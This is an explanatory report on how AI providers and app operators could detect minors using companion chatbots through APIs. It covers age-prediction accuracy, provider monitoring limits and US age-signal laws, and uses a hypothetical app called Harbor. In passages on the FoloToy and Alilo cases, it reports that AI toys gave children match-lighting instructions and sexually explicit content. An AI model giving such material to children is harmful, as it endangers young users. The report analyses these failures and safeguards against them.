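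OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors activity on its services for violations and gives its customers some tools for detecting harmful content. OpenAI suspended FoloToy in mid-November 2025, after PIRG had reported its findings. An OpenAI spokesperson told Veltman that the company's rules apply to every developer who uses the API (*Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025). Nothing in these statements suggests that OpenAI's own monitoring had identified FoloToy's bear before PIRG did.

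On November 19, FoloToy's chief executive told Bacon (2025), in *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?*, that the company had withdrawn Kumma and its other AI products from its website and begun its own safety audit. After the suspension, the company's website listed a new supplier for the bear, a chatbot from ByteDance's Coze platform, according to AFP. Kumma was on sale again by the end of the month, after what FoloToy described as a full week of review.

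Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that FoloToy's portal now offered two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. On that basis, the headline says OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access, but neither company confirmed it. When PIRG asked OpenAI again while preparing its March 2026 report, OpenAI said that FoloToy's access was still revoked, even though FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1.

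Both statements could be true. PIRG raised the possibility that FoloToy was lying about the model. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have opened a new account under another name, which would have been easy given how little OpenAI asked at sign-up. Landymore also suggests that it may have been using one of OpenAI's downloadable models, in which case the "GPT-5.1" label would be wrong. FoloToy might also have bought access through an intermediary. OpenAI could confirm that it had closed an account, but it didn't give PIRG enough information to rule out any of these explanations.

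OpenAI had a similar problem with Alilo, the maker of the bunny. It told Ars Technica (*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*) that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain, but was investigating whether Alilo was sending traffic through its API anyway. A search by domain could easily miss a toymaker that had hired a contractor to build its chatbot or had signed up with an ordinary webmail address.

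PIRG tested both toys again for its 2026 report. Kumma had improved, but the bunny gave sexually explicit information for the second year running, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (2026). Kumma's improvement may have come from a newer model, better filters or the bad publicity, and the retest can't distinguish between these causes. After PIRG shared its new findings, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed their online listings for the toys it had flagged, which they could do without knowing whose model was inside.

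### What the provider can't see

OpenAI could at least suspend an account. Providers can often do less, sometimes because of rules that protect users' privacy.

OpenAI's guidance requires zero data retention for the personal data of children under 13, so OpenAI has the fewest conversations to examine later from the apps with the youngest users. It may still be able to scan a message while the model is answering it. But if someone complains about a chat two months later, OpenAI would have to ask the operator for the text.

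Google logs paid traffic, but it might not be allowed to search those logs for breaches of its age rule. It also collects usage details, which may include IP addresses and device identifiers. Because Harbor's server sends the requests, those details would normally identify the server, not Ines's phone.

On the unpaid service, Google's human reviewers may read what developers send, but Google first disconnects it from the developer's account, API key and cloud project. A reviewer who read Ines's message about her chemistry test might well conclude that a teenager wrote it, but couldn't tell that it came from Harbor.

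Harbor is also harder to check if it buys access through a reseller or a routing service, because the provider may see only the intermediary's account, with Harbor's traffic mixed in with other customers' traffic. The provider can ask the intermediary to identify the customer, but it can't open test accounts on an app it doesn't know about. OpenAI now requires companies to get approval before giving others direct access to its models. This should help OpenAI identify intermediaries, but it won't automatically learn who each of their customers is.

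Operators can also switch models. Kumma's owners could do so through the portal. When PIRG's researchers chose a model from Mistral, the bear gave them step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. If Harbor divides its chats between two providers, each sees only part of what Ines writes. If one provider suspends Harbor, Harbor can run Theo on the other's model the same evening, though Theo's replies may change slightly.

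If Harbor runs an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own machines, there is no outside provider that could close its account. A hosting company that runs such a model for Harbor could make the same checks as any other provider, but an operator that wants to avoid those checks can choose a host that doesn't make them.

A provider can still confirm from its own records which model an operator uses. OpenAI advises organisations that serve minors to use its most current flagship models because they have the latest protections. It can check whether they follow that advice without an audit, at least for accounts it knows serve minors.

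### Should providers have to check more?

PIRG thinks a provider can confirm that an operator keeps minors out. In a letter reposted by markmgiese (2026), the group complains that AI companies barely vet the developers they supply. R.J. Cross, a co-author of its reports, told Landymore that if she ran an AI company, she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children. She also objects that companies that haven't released a child-safe chatbot of their own let anyone with a credit card build one from the same technology. OpenAI told PIRG in 2025 that no one under 13 was allowed to use any of its models, which toymakers were using at the time.

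The practical argument for vetting is that a few large providers supply many small operators, some of them abroad and some, like Nomi's, without dedicated safety staff. A provider can cut off an app within minutes, wherever its operator is based, while a regulator may need months to act. Asking about users' ages at sign-up also costs little, as Anthropic has shown by doing it.

The main counterargument is Anthropic's view that operators are best placed to deal with the risks because they control their own products. This is largely right for age checks, since Harbor can require a selfie from Ines and the provider can't. But that doesn't mean the provider should leave Harbor unsupervised, because Harbor may have no reason to install a good age check even if it can.

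Cost is a more serious objection, but how serious depends on how many operators the provider has to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 50,000 API customers and spends four hours a year testing each one. That would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 full-time employees, most of whom would be testing products that aren't companion apps, such as accounting software and recipe apps. If 500 of the customers run companion apps, testing only those would take 2,000 hours, or one full-time employee. To do this, the provider has to know which customers run companion apps, which is the best reason for asking at sign-up.

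Vetting also works best on honest companies. PIRG used a company name containing the word "toy", but a developer with something to hide would choose a less revealing name and deny that children use the product. Strict providers would lose some of these customers to less strict ones or to open-weight models. Vetting would still catch careless operators, and many weak age gates probably result from carelessness or cost-cutting rather than a plan to deceive the provider.

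Closer supervision would also reduce users' privacy. To check Harbor's age check thoroughly, a provider might keep more conversations, read more of them or collect proof of age for named users of a romance app. Nearly all the adults affected would have done nothing wrong. Providers also have a legal reason not to investigate. Lawmakers could weaken it by protecting providers that investigate and act promptly. New York has chosen a blunter remedy for toys, banning the manufacture and sale of children's AI chat toys for five years, according to The Korea Daily's *AI toy ban* (2026).

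A modest duty seems easier to justify than none. A provider could ask each new customer what the product is called, who uses it and what keeps minors out, then open test accounts on the companion apps and test again when it receives a complaint. It wouldn't need to store any extra conversations. These checks would have exposed Harbor's birth-date field, but the provider still wouldn't have known that Ines was 15. To learn that, it would have to infer her age from what she writes or get it from a company that has checked.

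## Predicting users' ages from API traffic

OpenAI and Anthropic both look for minors among the users of their own chatbots, including minors who claimed to be adults at sign-up. If a provider could do the same with API traffic, it wouldn't have to rely on Harbor to find out that Ines is under 18. But much of the information used to detect minors stays with the operator, and the text that does reach the provider is a poor guide to age in a companion chat.

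### How ChatGPT and Claude look for minors

OpenAI started rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from how long the account has existed, the hours when it is active, usage patterns over time and the age the user stated. For likely minors, ChatGPT restricts some material, including graphic violence, depictions of self-harm and romantic or sexual role-play. When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it defaults to the safer version. An adult can get the full version back by taking a selfie through Persona, a vendor that Character.AI also uses.

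The system has changed since then. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about among the possible signals. Predictions can change over time, so an account that has had the adult version for months may lose it. To verify a user's age, Persona may ask for a selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country, and it deletes them within seven days. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user's age is verified. Since August 18, OpenAI has automatically placed likely minors in ChatGPT for Teens, which adds study tools and more notifications for parents, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

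Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* groups OpenAI's system with YouTube's. *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (Vaishnavi J, 2025) reports that Google, which owns YouTube, was testing models in the US in 2025 that used search history, viewing patterns and account age. These systems all depend on a long record of one person's behaviour.

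Anthropic relies more openly on what users write. In December 2025 it said that its classifiers, small AI models that scan conversations, flag any user of its Claude.ai chatbot who mentions being under 18. The company reviews each flag and disables the account if it confirms that the user is a minor. It was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company now disables accounts when it detects "indicators of minor activity", which it doesn't list. Users can get their accounts back by passing a check with Yoti, using a selfie, an identity document or Yoti's app. Anthropic receives only a pass or fail result.

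Being wrongly flagged as a minor is worse for an adult on Claude than on ChatGPT. They lose their Claude account until they pass the check, but on ChatGPT they can ignore the selfie request and keep using the teen version.

### How often the predictions are wrong

Neither company publishes an error rate. The best available figure is from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, summarised by The Decoder, that OpenAI's system had classed minors as adults in about 12% of cases. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so if that rate applied to all of them, the system would have treated about 12 million minors as adults. The error rate mattered especially because OpenAI was preparing an "adult mode" with erotic text. OpenAI had planned to launch it at the start of 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, but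 then postponed it indefinitely.

There is no matching figure for adults whom the system mistook for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults stuck in teen mode, some of whom saw the request to prove their age as an invasion of privacy. The complaints are evidence that this error happens, but they don't measure how often. Without that number, the 12% is hard to interpret, because a system could miss no minors by flagging every user as a minor.

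An outside test gave a much worse result. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds and wrote as younger teenagers, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, adds that the testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week on subjects like puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They eventually wrote several times that they were 13. ChatGPT responded by describing what people are like at 13, but the account stayed in the adult category.

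This test can't establish an error rate. The accounts were few and presumably new, and adult testers may have used them at times and in ways that looked adult to the system. A week may also be too short for a method based on patterns over time. But these limits don't explain why a plain statement of age had no effect. The model that wrote the reply had the stated age, but the system that sets the account's category either didn't receive it or didn't give it enough weight. To protect minors on Harbor, a provider would have to connect the two as well as build a good classifier.

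### Which signals reach the provider through the API

OpenAI's system predicts the age of an account holder. Over the API, the account holder is Harbor, so most of the signals are missing or describe Harbor rather than the person using its app.

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes a safety identifier that an operator can attach to each request, a string that stays the same for each user. The operator makes it by hashing the user's email address or account number, which scrambles it so that OpenAI can link the user's requests to each other without learning the user's name. OpenAI recommends these identifiers for apps with individual users but doesn't require them.

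| Signal | In ChatGPT | Through Harbor's API key | If Harbor adds a stable identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | When the user signed up | When Harbor signed up | When the identifier first appeared |
| Hours of activity | One person's hours | All users' requests mixed together | One person's hours, with no time zone |
| Usage patterns | One person's habits over time | Harbor's total traffic | How often one person chats, but not what else they do in the app |
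| Stated age | The birth date from sign-up | Nothing, unless Harbor includes it | Nothing, unless Harbor includes it |
| Topics and wording | The user's conversations | The new message and the history Harbor selects | The same, but linked from one request to the next |
| Selfie or document | The provider can request it | Only Harbor can request it | Only Harbor can request it |

If Ines writes before 8 a.m., stops until mid-afternoon, and does this only on school days, the pattern is fairly informative about her age. The provider would need an identifier to pick out her requests from those of thousands of other users and recover this pattern. With the identifier, the provider could perhaps also guess her time zone from the hours when she sleeps.

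An app that doesn't register its users has no account number to hash. According to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, an operator can send a session ID for people who aren't logged in, but the history starts again whenever that ID changes. Under zero data retention, a provider could still scan each message as it arrived, but to combine small clues from several weeks it would have to store something about the user between messages.

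The text of users' messages is the signal most likely to reach the provider. Harbor may drop old messages from the history, but it has to send each new one at least once for the model to answer it. If Ines types that she is 15, the provider gets that sentence unless Harbor edits it first or sends that chat to a different provider. Anthropic's original method of flagging users who mention their age would therefore be easier to apply to API traffic than OpenAI's method.

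Harbor could predict Ines's age better than the provider could, because it has her hours of use, her payment records and the whole conversation. Character.AI already predicts its users' ages with its own model. The argument for having the provider predict ages is that some operators won't do it themselves.

### What providers run on API traffic today

No provider is publicly known to run age prediction on API traffic, though one could be doing so without having announced it. OpenAI announced its system for ChatGPT's consumer plans only, and its guidance on under-18s leaves age assurance over the API to the operator. The guidance advises operators to use any safety tools OpenAI "may provide" for particular groups of users, including minors, so OpenAI could offer something later. Anthropic monitors API traffic for violations of its Usage Policy, but it describes its search for under-age users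 only in connection with its consumer product.

OpenAI already has much of the system needed to act on age predictions. It classifies API requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the customer's access to the model. It can also delay a reply while it runs extra checks, or block a single safety identifier. OpenAI currently describes these individual blocks as a response to suspicious biological or chemical activity. An age classifier could use the same process, but the penalties would need to change because OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier. That may be tolerable for a suspected weapons-maker, but it would be unacceptable for an adult mistaken for a minor after mentioning a chemistry test.

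Being under 18 isn't necessarily a violation, either. Anthropic lets operators serve minors, so it would learn nothing new from a flag on a tutoring app. The same flag on a Gemini app could be evidence that the operator had broken Google's rule. The provider has to know whom an app is supposed to serve before it can interpret a flag.

### Inferring age from text

The closest research to Harbor's situation is *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They tried to detect users under 18 from a conversation alone, with no account, face or device data. Their dataset contains 8,328 synthetic Chinese dialogues. Roughly half are requests for personal support, generated from anonymised posts on a help-seeking site, and the rest are study conversations based on school textbooks or adult courses and exams.

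Nobody in the 1,665 test dialogues gave their age or school stage directly, so the model had to infer age from other clues. Half the dialogues were from minors, and the adults included university students and people preparing for professional exams. The researchers compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite working from a single prompt with the same model in a more structured process, which required it to support its answer with quotations from the dialogue and attach each clue to the right person. A mother who mentions her son's homework, or an adult who remembers school, shouldn't count as a minor.

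With the single prompt, the model caught 88% of the minors, and 83% of its flags were correct. The structured process caught 90%, and 94% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that the structured process wrongly flagged about 6% of the adults. Without access to similar past cases and other context, it caught 92% of the minors but, by the same calculation, wrongly flagged about 14% of the adults.

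People find the task hard too. Fifty adults read 40 of the dialogues, mostly difficult ones, and judged 72.6% correctly on average. They judged 54.8% of the borderline dialogues correctly, not much better than guessing.

The figures may differ on Harbor. Its ordinary adult users might be easier to recognise than the students in the test, but real people write less tidily than synthetic users. Zhang and colleagues didn't test other languages or a live platform, and they warn against taking serious automated action based on the output alone.

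Their method relies mainly on facts about the speaker's life. Style is a much weaker clue. Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, using three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Six AI models had to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old mentioned hockey tickets.

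Claude Fable 5 identified the 17-year-old's answer in 33 of 36 trials, but DeepSeek V4 did so in only 4 of 42 and assigned it to an adult the rest of the time. When Lee asked for an age without offering choices, even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got within three years of 17 only a third of the time, and three models never did. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether they were right or higher when they were wrong.

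Lee chose only three texts, all of which run against the stereotype, so they can't show how often models misjudge teenagers in general. But they show why Harbor's provider shouldn't treat adult-sounding writing as evidence that a user is an adult. The teenager in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* wasn't even trying to deceive anyone.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, uses a simpler set of rules. To find Reddit posts by 13- to 17-year-olds, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini look for one direct statement of age, one very strong clue plus a moderate one, or at least three moderate clues. School timetables and exams counted, but slang and emotional tone weren't enough alone. Ines's message about her chemistry test might just qualify, because it mentions a test and the first period of the school day,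 and her trouble with her mother could count as a third clue. The researchers used the results only to select posts, not as verified ages.

Other research is of limited use here. *SocialMaze* (2025), a benchmark of social reasoning, includes a test of guessing age from comments, but its youngest band is 18 to 34, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can recognise minors. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) gave models whole X profiles, which contain far more information than Harbor sends. Even so, age was the hardest attribute to predict for the study's 48 synthetic accounts.

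Estimating age from voice can also be unreliable, even for young children. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and Casal (2026) tested three models on recordings of children under 13. The models classified the children as over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses, and every model that gave ages estimated that some children aged 5 to 11 were over 18.

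Some of the worst errors came from the software around the models. One library encoded the recordings twice without reporting a fault, and a model then estimated that children aged 5 to 10 were in their thirties and forties. The successor that replaced another model during the study refused nearly every question about age. A provider would therefore need to test the whole system, from microphone to result, and retest it whenever any part changed. If Harbor converted speech to text before sending it, the provider would have no voice to analyse.

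### Why companion chats are harder

Users of a companion app may write in character, as the model does, while users of a study app mostly write as themselves.

Suppose a 34-year-old on Harbor plays a pupil at a school for wizards. He complains about homework, dreads an exam and fears a letter home. Ines, in her story with Theo, shares a flat above a record shop and has to be at work by nine. A classifier that took both stories literally would mistake him for a child and her for an adult. Some teenagers will play adults to fool the app, but many will do it because imagining adult life is fun.

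The operator's own text can also mislead a provider that is trying to predict a user's age. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of intimate role-play with chatbots, coded character descriptions separately for the character's age and the age assigned to the user, because a description can specify both. If Theo's instructions introduce the user as his 21-year-old girlfriend, the provider receives the role's age, which is the same for everyone who chooses Theo, whether they are 15 or 50.

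API requests normally label which parts come from the operator, the user and the model, so a classifier could read only the user's words. That would exclude Theo's age, but also the context that shows the conversation is a game. The labels also don't help when an operator pastes the history into one block or replaces it with a summary. "She has work at nine" could then be a saved fact about Ines or a detail from the record-shop story, and the provider can't always tell which.

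The best evidence of a user's age may come from moments when they break from the story. Ines's message about being unable to sleep before a chemistry test, for example, has nothing to do with the record shop. A remark about an ordinary obligation is more likely to be true than something said in role-play. This suggests giving small practical details more weight than long passages of role-play, though none of these studies has tested the idea on companion chats.

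### How many flags would be right

Even a fairly accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if few users are minors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of an app's 100,000 users are minors, and that a classifier catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

In a group of 10,000 minors and 90,000 adults, a classifier that flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults would flag 9,000 minors and 4,500 adults. Two thirds of its 13,500 flags would be right, and it would miss 1,000 minors. If only 2% of the 100,000 users were minors, it would flag 1,800 minors and 4,900 adults, so only about 27% of its flags would be right. The classifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but the second group has more adults who can be wrongly flagged and fewer minors to find.

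| Share of users who are minors | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Minors missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 67% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 500 | 49% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 200 | 27% |

The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here *p* is the share of users who are minors, *r* is the share of minors the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of adults it wrongly flags. For 90% of flags to be right in the app where 2% of users are minors, with the same catch rate, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of adults, or one in 500.

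Zhang and colleagues reported 94% on a test set in which half the dialogues came from minors. By the same formula, with their classifier's error rates, about 62% of flags would be right in an app where 10% of users are minors, and about 23% where 2% are. The invented classifier is therefore slightly better than theirs, before any allowance for role-play.

The calculation assumes one decision per user. A provider without user identifiers would have to judge each request separately, which gives the classifier many more chances to be wrong. If each message from an adult had an independent 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged, an adult who sent 1,000 messages would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Real errors tend to cluster on the same people, so the figure would probably be lower, but heavy users would still get more false flags than occasional ones.

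Flags that are unreliable for individuals can still be useful for judging an app. In the example, an app with no minors would have 5% of its users flagged, and the app with 10% minors has 13.5% flagged. A provider that knew its error rates could work backwards:

*p* = (share of users flagged − f) ÷ (r − f)

For the second app this gives (13.5% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 10%. The provider could estimate how many minors use Harbor without deciding whether Ines is one of them. But the estimate depends heavily on *f*. If the classifier flags 8% of adults on role-play apps instead of 5%, the same 13.5% means that under 7% of users are minors. To rely on this method, a provider would need to measure the classifier's errors on companion chats from users whose ages it knew.

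### What a provider could do with a flag

The least disruptive response is for the provider to return the flag to Harbor along with Theo's reply. Harbor knows which user's message it forwarded, so it can match the flag to Ines's account without the provider learning who she is. It could then ask her for a selfie or document, though those checks also have error rates. Most of the 4,500 wrongly flagged adults could show that they are adults this way, and the other 85,500 adults wouldn't have to prove anything.

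This works only if Harbor acts on the flags. A provider could require that in its contract and investigate operators that keep sending adult romance to repeatedly flagged accounts, though it might struggle to recognise those accounts without identifiers. A high rate of flags across an app would also be a good reason for the provider to open test accounts or ask for the age-check vendor's records.

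The provider could instead have the model decline romance whenever it flags a user. This protects minors even if Harbor does nothing, but in the 2% app it takes romance away from 4,900 adults to protect 1,800 minors. Those adults might find that Theo had suddenly stopped being romantic, with no explanation and no way to appeal. ChatGPT users can at least see their age category in their settings. Harbor would get the complaints and might move to a provider that doesn't do this.

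At these error rates, it is hard to justify cutting off a user because of one flag, except perhaps when the user has plainly stated their age outside a story. Even then, the user may be joking, or may be an adult typing "I'm 15" as part of a role.

Responding to flags doesn't help the minors whom the classifier misses. The absence of a flag isn't evidence that a user is an adult. Zhang and colleagues designed their system to return "not a minor" when a dialogue contained too little evidence, and they stress that this result doesn't verify adulthood. Harbor shouldn't be able to drop its own age check because the provider's classifier hasn't flagged a user.

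### Privacy, bias and legal knowledge

To find 2,000 minors in an app with 100,000 users, the provider has to examine the conversations of 98,000 adults. Many of those conversations are intimate, and the adults may not know which company is reading them. Vaishnavi J writes that age prediction in first-party products depends on behavioural data and comes close to surveillance, but that collecting less data can make it less accurate and leave younger teenagers unprotected. This conflict between privacy and protection is sharper over the API. A ChatGPT user who objects to prediction can verify their age, if that option is available to them, and OpenAI then stops predicting. Harbor's users can't opt out this way unless Harbor and the provider make it possible.

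Scanning each message and returning a flag, without storing either, is much easier to defend than building an age profile over months. It is somewhat less accurate, because it can't combine a timetable mentioned in September with a birthday mentioned in November. Harbor already holds that history and could do the long-term analysis itself.

Stored age flags would also be sensitive records. Some of the states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 objected to the company keeping data from under-age users, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. Those suits concern ChatGPT, but any provider that kept a list of suspected minors and their romantic conversations would be taking an obvious risk.

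The errors would affect some groups more than others. Adults who teach, study, live with their parents or write in a second language may look younger than they are, while Lee's 17-year-old looked older because of careful writing. These guesses are reasonable but untested, because the research doesn't break down errors in companion chats by group. A provider can look up how the accuracy of face estimation varies by sex and birthplace, but for text it would have to run the comparison itself, in every language its operators' users write in.

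In an app where 2% of users are minors, a single flag is more likely to be wrong than right, so it would be weak evidence that the provider or Harbor actually knew Ines was a minor. Thousands of flags from one app are much better evidence that some of its users are minors, so a provider couldn't safely collect them and do nothing.

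## Sending an age signal with the API request

A classifier would have to infer Ines's age, which her phone already has on record because a parent entered her real birth date when setting it up. For that date to affect Theo's replies, her age range has to get from the phone to Harbor, and then from Harbor to the model provider. Apple and Google have built the connection from phone to app, and California is about to make it compulsory. There is no standard connection between the app and the provider.

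### From the phone to the app

With Apple's interface, Declared Age Range, Harbor's app specifies up to three age limits, such as 13, 16 and 18, and the phone asks the user for permission to share the range they fall in. The user can decline, according to Apple's developer page *AgeRangeService*. If Ines agrees, Harbor learns that she is between 13 and 15, but not her birth date. In a family group, a parent can set the phone to always share a child's range, ask each time or never share it, according to Apple's *Declared Age Range*.

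The reply also shows where the age came from. PPC Land reports that Apple first distinguished ages set by the user from ages set by a parent or guardian, and later added labels for ages checked against a payment method or a government ID.

Google's version, Play Age Signals, returns one of four ranges by default: 0–12, 13–15, 16–17 or 18+. Google's *Understand age signals responses* describes four tiers of evidence. Tier A is an age the user gave, which Google may not have confirmed, and tier B is an age that a parent manages. Tier C covers checks by credit card, email address, selfie, government ID or tax ID, so it groups very weak evidence with fairly strong evidence. Tier D requires either a digital ID or both a government ID and a selfie.

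Google returns tiers C and D only where the law requires age verification, as in Texas. Elsewhere, Google reports tier A both for an adult who has proved their age with a digital ID and chooses to share it and for someone who only typed a birth date, so Harbor can't tell the two apart.

As of July 2026, the interface's coverage was also limited to Brazil and to Texas accounts created after May 28, according to Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)*. Google then announced it would add Australia and Canada by mid-August and the rest of the world later in the year.

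### California's rule from January

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1043 in October 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. AB 1856 amended it in September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1856* reproduces the signed text. When someone sets up a device, the operating system must ask for the primary user's age or birth date. An app must request an age signal when the user downloads and launches it. The signal puts the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law does not give the user an option to refuse.

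Once Harbor receives the signal, the law treats it as actually knowing Ines's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. Harbor could no longer rely on the age of 19 she entered, and it may depart from the signal only if it has "clear and convincing" information of its own. The law's examples mostly involve ages supplied by an account holder, who must be an adult or the user's parent, so an age entered by a 15-year-old probably doesn't qualify.

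The same exception can work against Harbor. If the phone lists Ines as an adult but she has plainly told Theo that she is 15, Harbor is not allowed to willfully disregard what she said. If her age bracket is inconvenient, Harbor is also not allowed to prompt her to change her age in the phone's settings.

AB 1043 doesn't set rules for how Harbor must treat a 15-year-old. Hutnik, VanDruff and colleagues (2025) explain in *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* that those duties come from other laws. These now include SB 1119, the companion chatbot law that relies on the age signal. Penalties under AB 1043 run up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation affecting 1,000 children could cost up to $2.5 million. The original law protected operating systems and app stores that passed on a wrong age in good faith,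 and AB 1856 extended that protection to developers.

Devices and apps already in use get more time. Operating system providers have until July 1, 2027 to offer the age question on devices set up before January 2027, and developers of many existing apps have until the same date to request a signal.

### The Texas and Utah app-store laws

Texas requires more of the app store. Its App Store Accountability Act makes stores verify every user's age and get a parent's permission before a minor downloads an app or buys anything inside one, according to HPPR's *Texas’ app age verification law allowed to go into effect for now* (2026). In Texas, Ines's mother would have had to approve Harbor before Ines could download it.

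Texas's app store law was due to start on January 1, 2026, but Judge Robert Pitman blocked it in December 2025, comparing it to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door. A federal appeals court let it take effect in late May. That court treated an app listing as an offer of a commercial transaction, so it applied a less demanding test than Pitman had (reasoning reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Texas Age Verification / Parental Consent Requirements for App Stores Likely Constitutional*, 2026). On July 6 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to keep enforcing the law while the lawsuits continue (Totenberg and Martin, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*, 2026). None of these rulings settles whether the law is constitutional.

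Utah passed the first such law in March 2025 but has since postponed its main duties to May 6, 2027. Mondaq's *Utah Amends App Store Accountability Act (ASAA)* explains that the state's attorney general can no longer enforce the law. Parents of a harmed child can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. After these changes, a technology trade group dropped its challenge to the law in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Effort To Invalidate Original Utah App Store Act Voluntarily Dismissed*.

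Utah also lets a developer ask the app store to keep minors from downloading its app, which would suit an adults-only romance app. The Motion Picture Association wanted a similar option in California. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), a committee analysis, notes that the option has some appeal for adult-only content, but warns that any developer who found the rules on minors inconvenient could use it to exclude minors. California didn't adopt the option.

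### When the phone's answer is missing or wrong

California doesn't require anyone to verify the age entered at set-up. If Ines had set up the phone herself and entered her age as 19, every app on it would receive "18 or over". Harbor could rely on that signal in good faith, even though it would be no better evidence than the birth date on Harbor's own sign-up screen. The signal probably wouldn't satisfy New York's stricter rule on self-declared ages.

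The signal also describes the device's primary user, who may not be the person typing. If Ines uses her mother's tablet, Harbor receives her mother's age range. The AVPA, a trade association for age-check companies, points out in *Why “Device-Only” age checks are a False Choice for lawmakers* (2026) that people share phones, borrow them and leave them unlocked. California's law doesn't make anyone liable when somebody other than the primary user uses the device.

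Websites are a larger gap. In April 2026, California legislators planned to have browsers pass the signal to sites that must verify ages, but later dropped the plan. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that saw the extension as a threat to speech, privacy and security, welcomed the change (Alajaji, 2026, *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law*). If Ines uses only Harbor's website, her phone sends Harbor no age signal. If she has also installed the app, what Harbor knows about her age range carries over when she logs in to the website from the same phone.

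Age signals are less reliable on computers than on phones. Apple lists its age-range interface as available on Macs, but a developer, oleksiikaharov, reported in the Apple forum thread *Declared Age Range API* that requests from a Mac app always failed. Winecoff and Cooper would limit any legal duty to phones and other mobile devices, because desktop users can install software from anywhere and sometimes modify the operating system.

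If a user or parent declines to share an age range, Harbor has to treat the user's age as "unknown". If it treats a refusal as "adult", Ines can get the adult version by tapping "don't share".

### What an API request can carry today

Even if Harbor has the right age range for Ines, it has no dedicated field in the API request for sending it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for API customers, suggests having users register and adds that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. But the guide describes no field for reporting the result of such a check, and no other major provider is known to offer one.

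The closest thing to an age signal is the safety identifier, the optional scrambled user ID. It carries no age, and OpenAI describes blocking individual users for biological and chemical risks, not for anything related to minors. The identifier doesn't carry over between sessions or between OpenAI's interfaces, so if Ines switched from typing to a voice call, Harbor would have to send it again. Harbor must also stop a blocked user from opening a new account.

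OpenAI doesn't yet share ages with developers either, although it predicts the ages of ChatGPT users. In *Age limitation in ChatGPT App submission*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, EdgarM asked how to keep minors out of a beauty app that runs inside ChatGPT. Mark G., who appears to work for OpenAI, replied that ChatGPT doesn't yet have built-in age controls for such apps. He thought a consent screen was reasonable but warned that it wouldn't verify anyone's age.

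Once an operator knows which users are minors, some tools can make the model safer for them. One is the child-safety system prompt that Anthropic may supply, though the company cautions that such measures are "not infallible" and should supplement the operator's own. Including the prompt would signal to the model that the user is likely a child. Anthropic could also recognise its own text in Harbor's requests and so identify those conversations without guessing anyone's age.

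OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes Under-18 Principles. For users aged 13 to 17, the model should avoid immersive romantic role-play even if it isn't explicit, take extra care with subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and encourage support from people offline. ChatGPT can apply these rules using its own record of the user's age. On Harbor, the model can get Ines's age only from Harbor or from what she writes.

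OpenAI's ready-made teen policies are written for gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model that checks whether a piece of text breaks a given policy. Harbor could use the model to check each of Theo's replies against the policy on romantic role-play and block the ones that break it, but it would first have to decide which users should get this filter.

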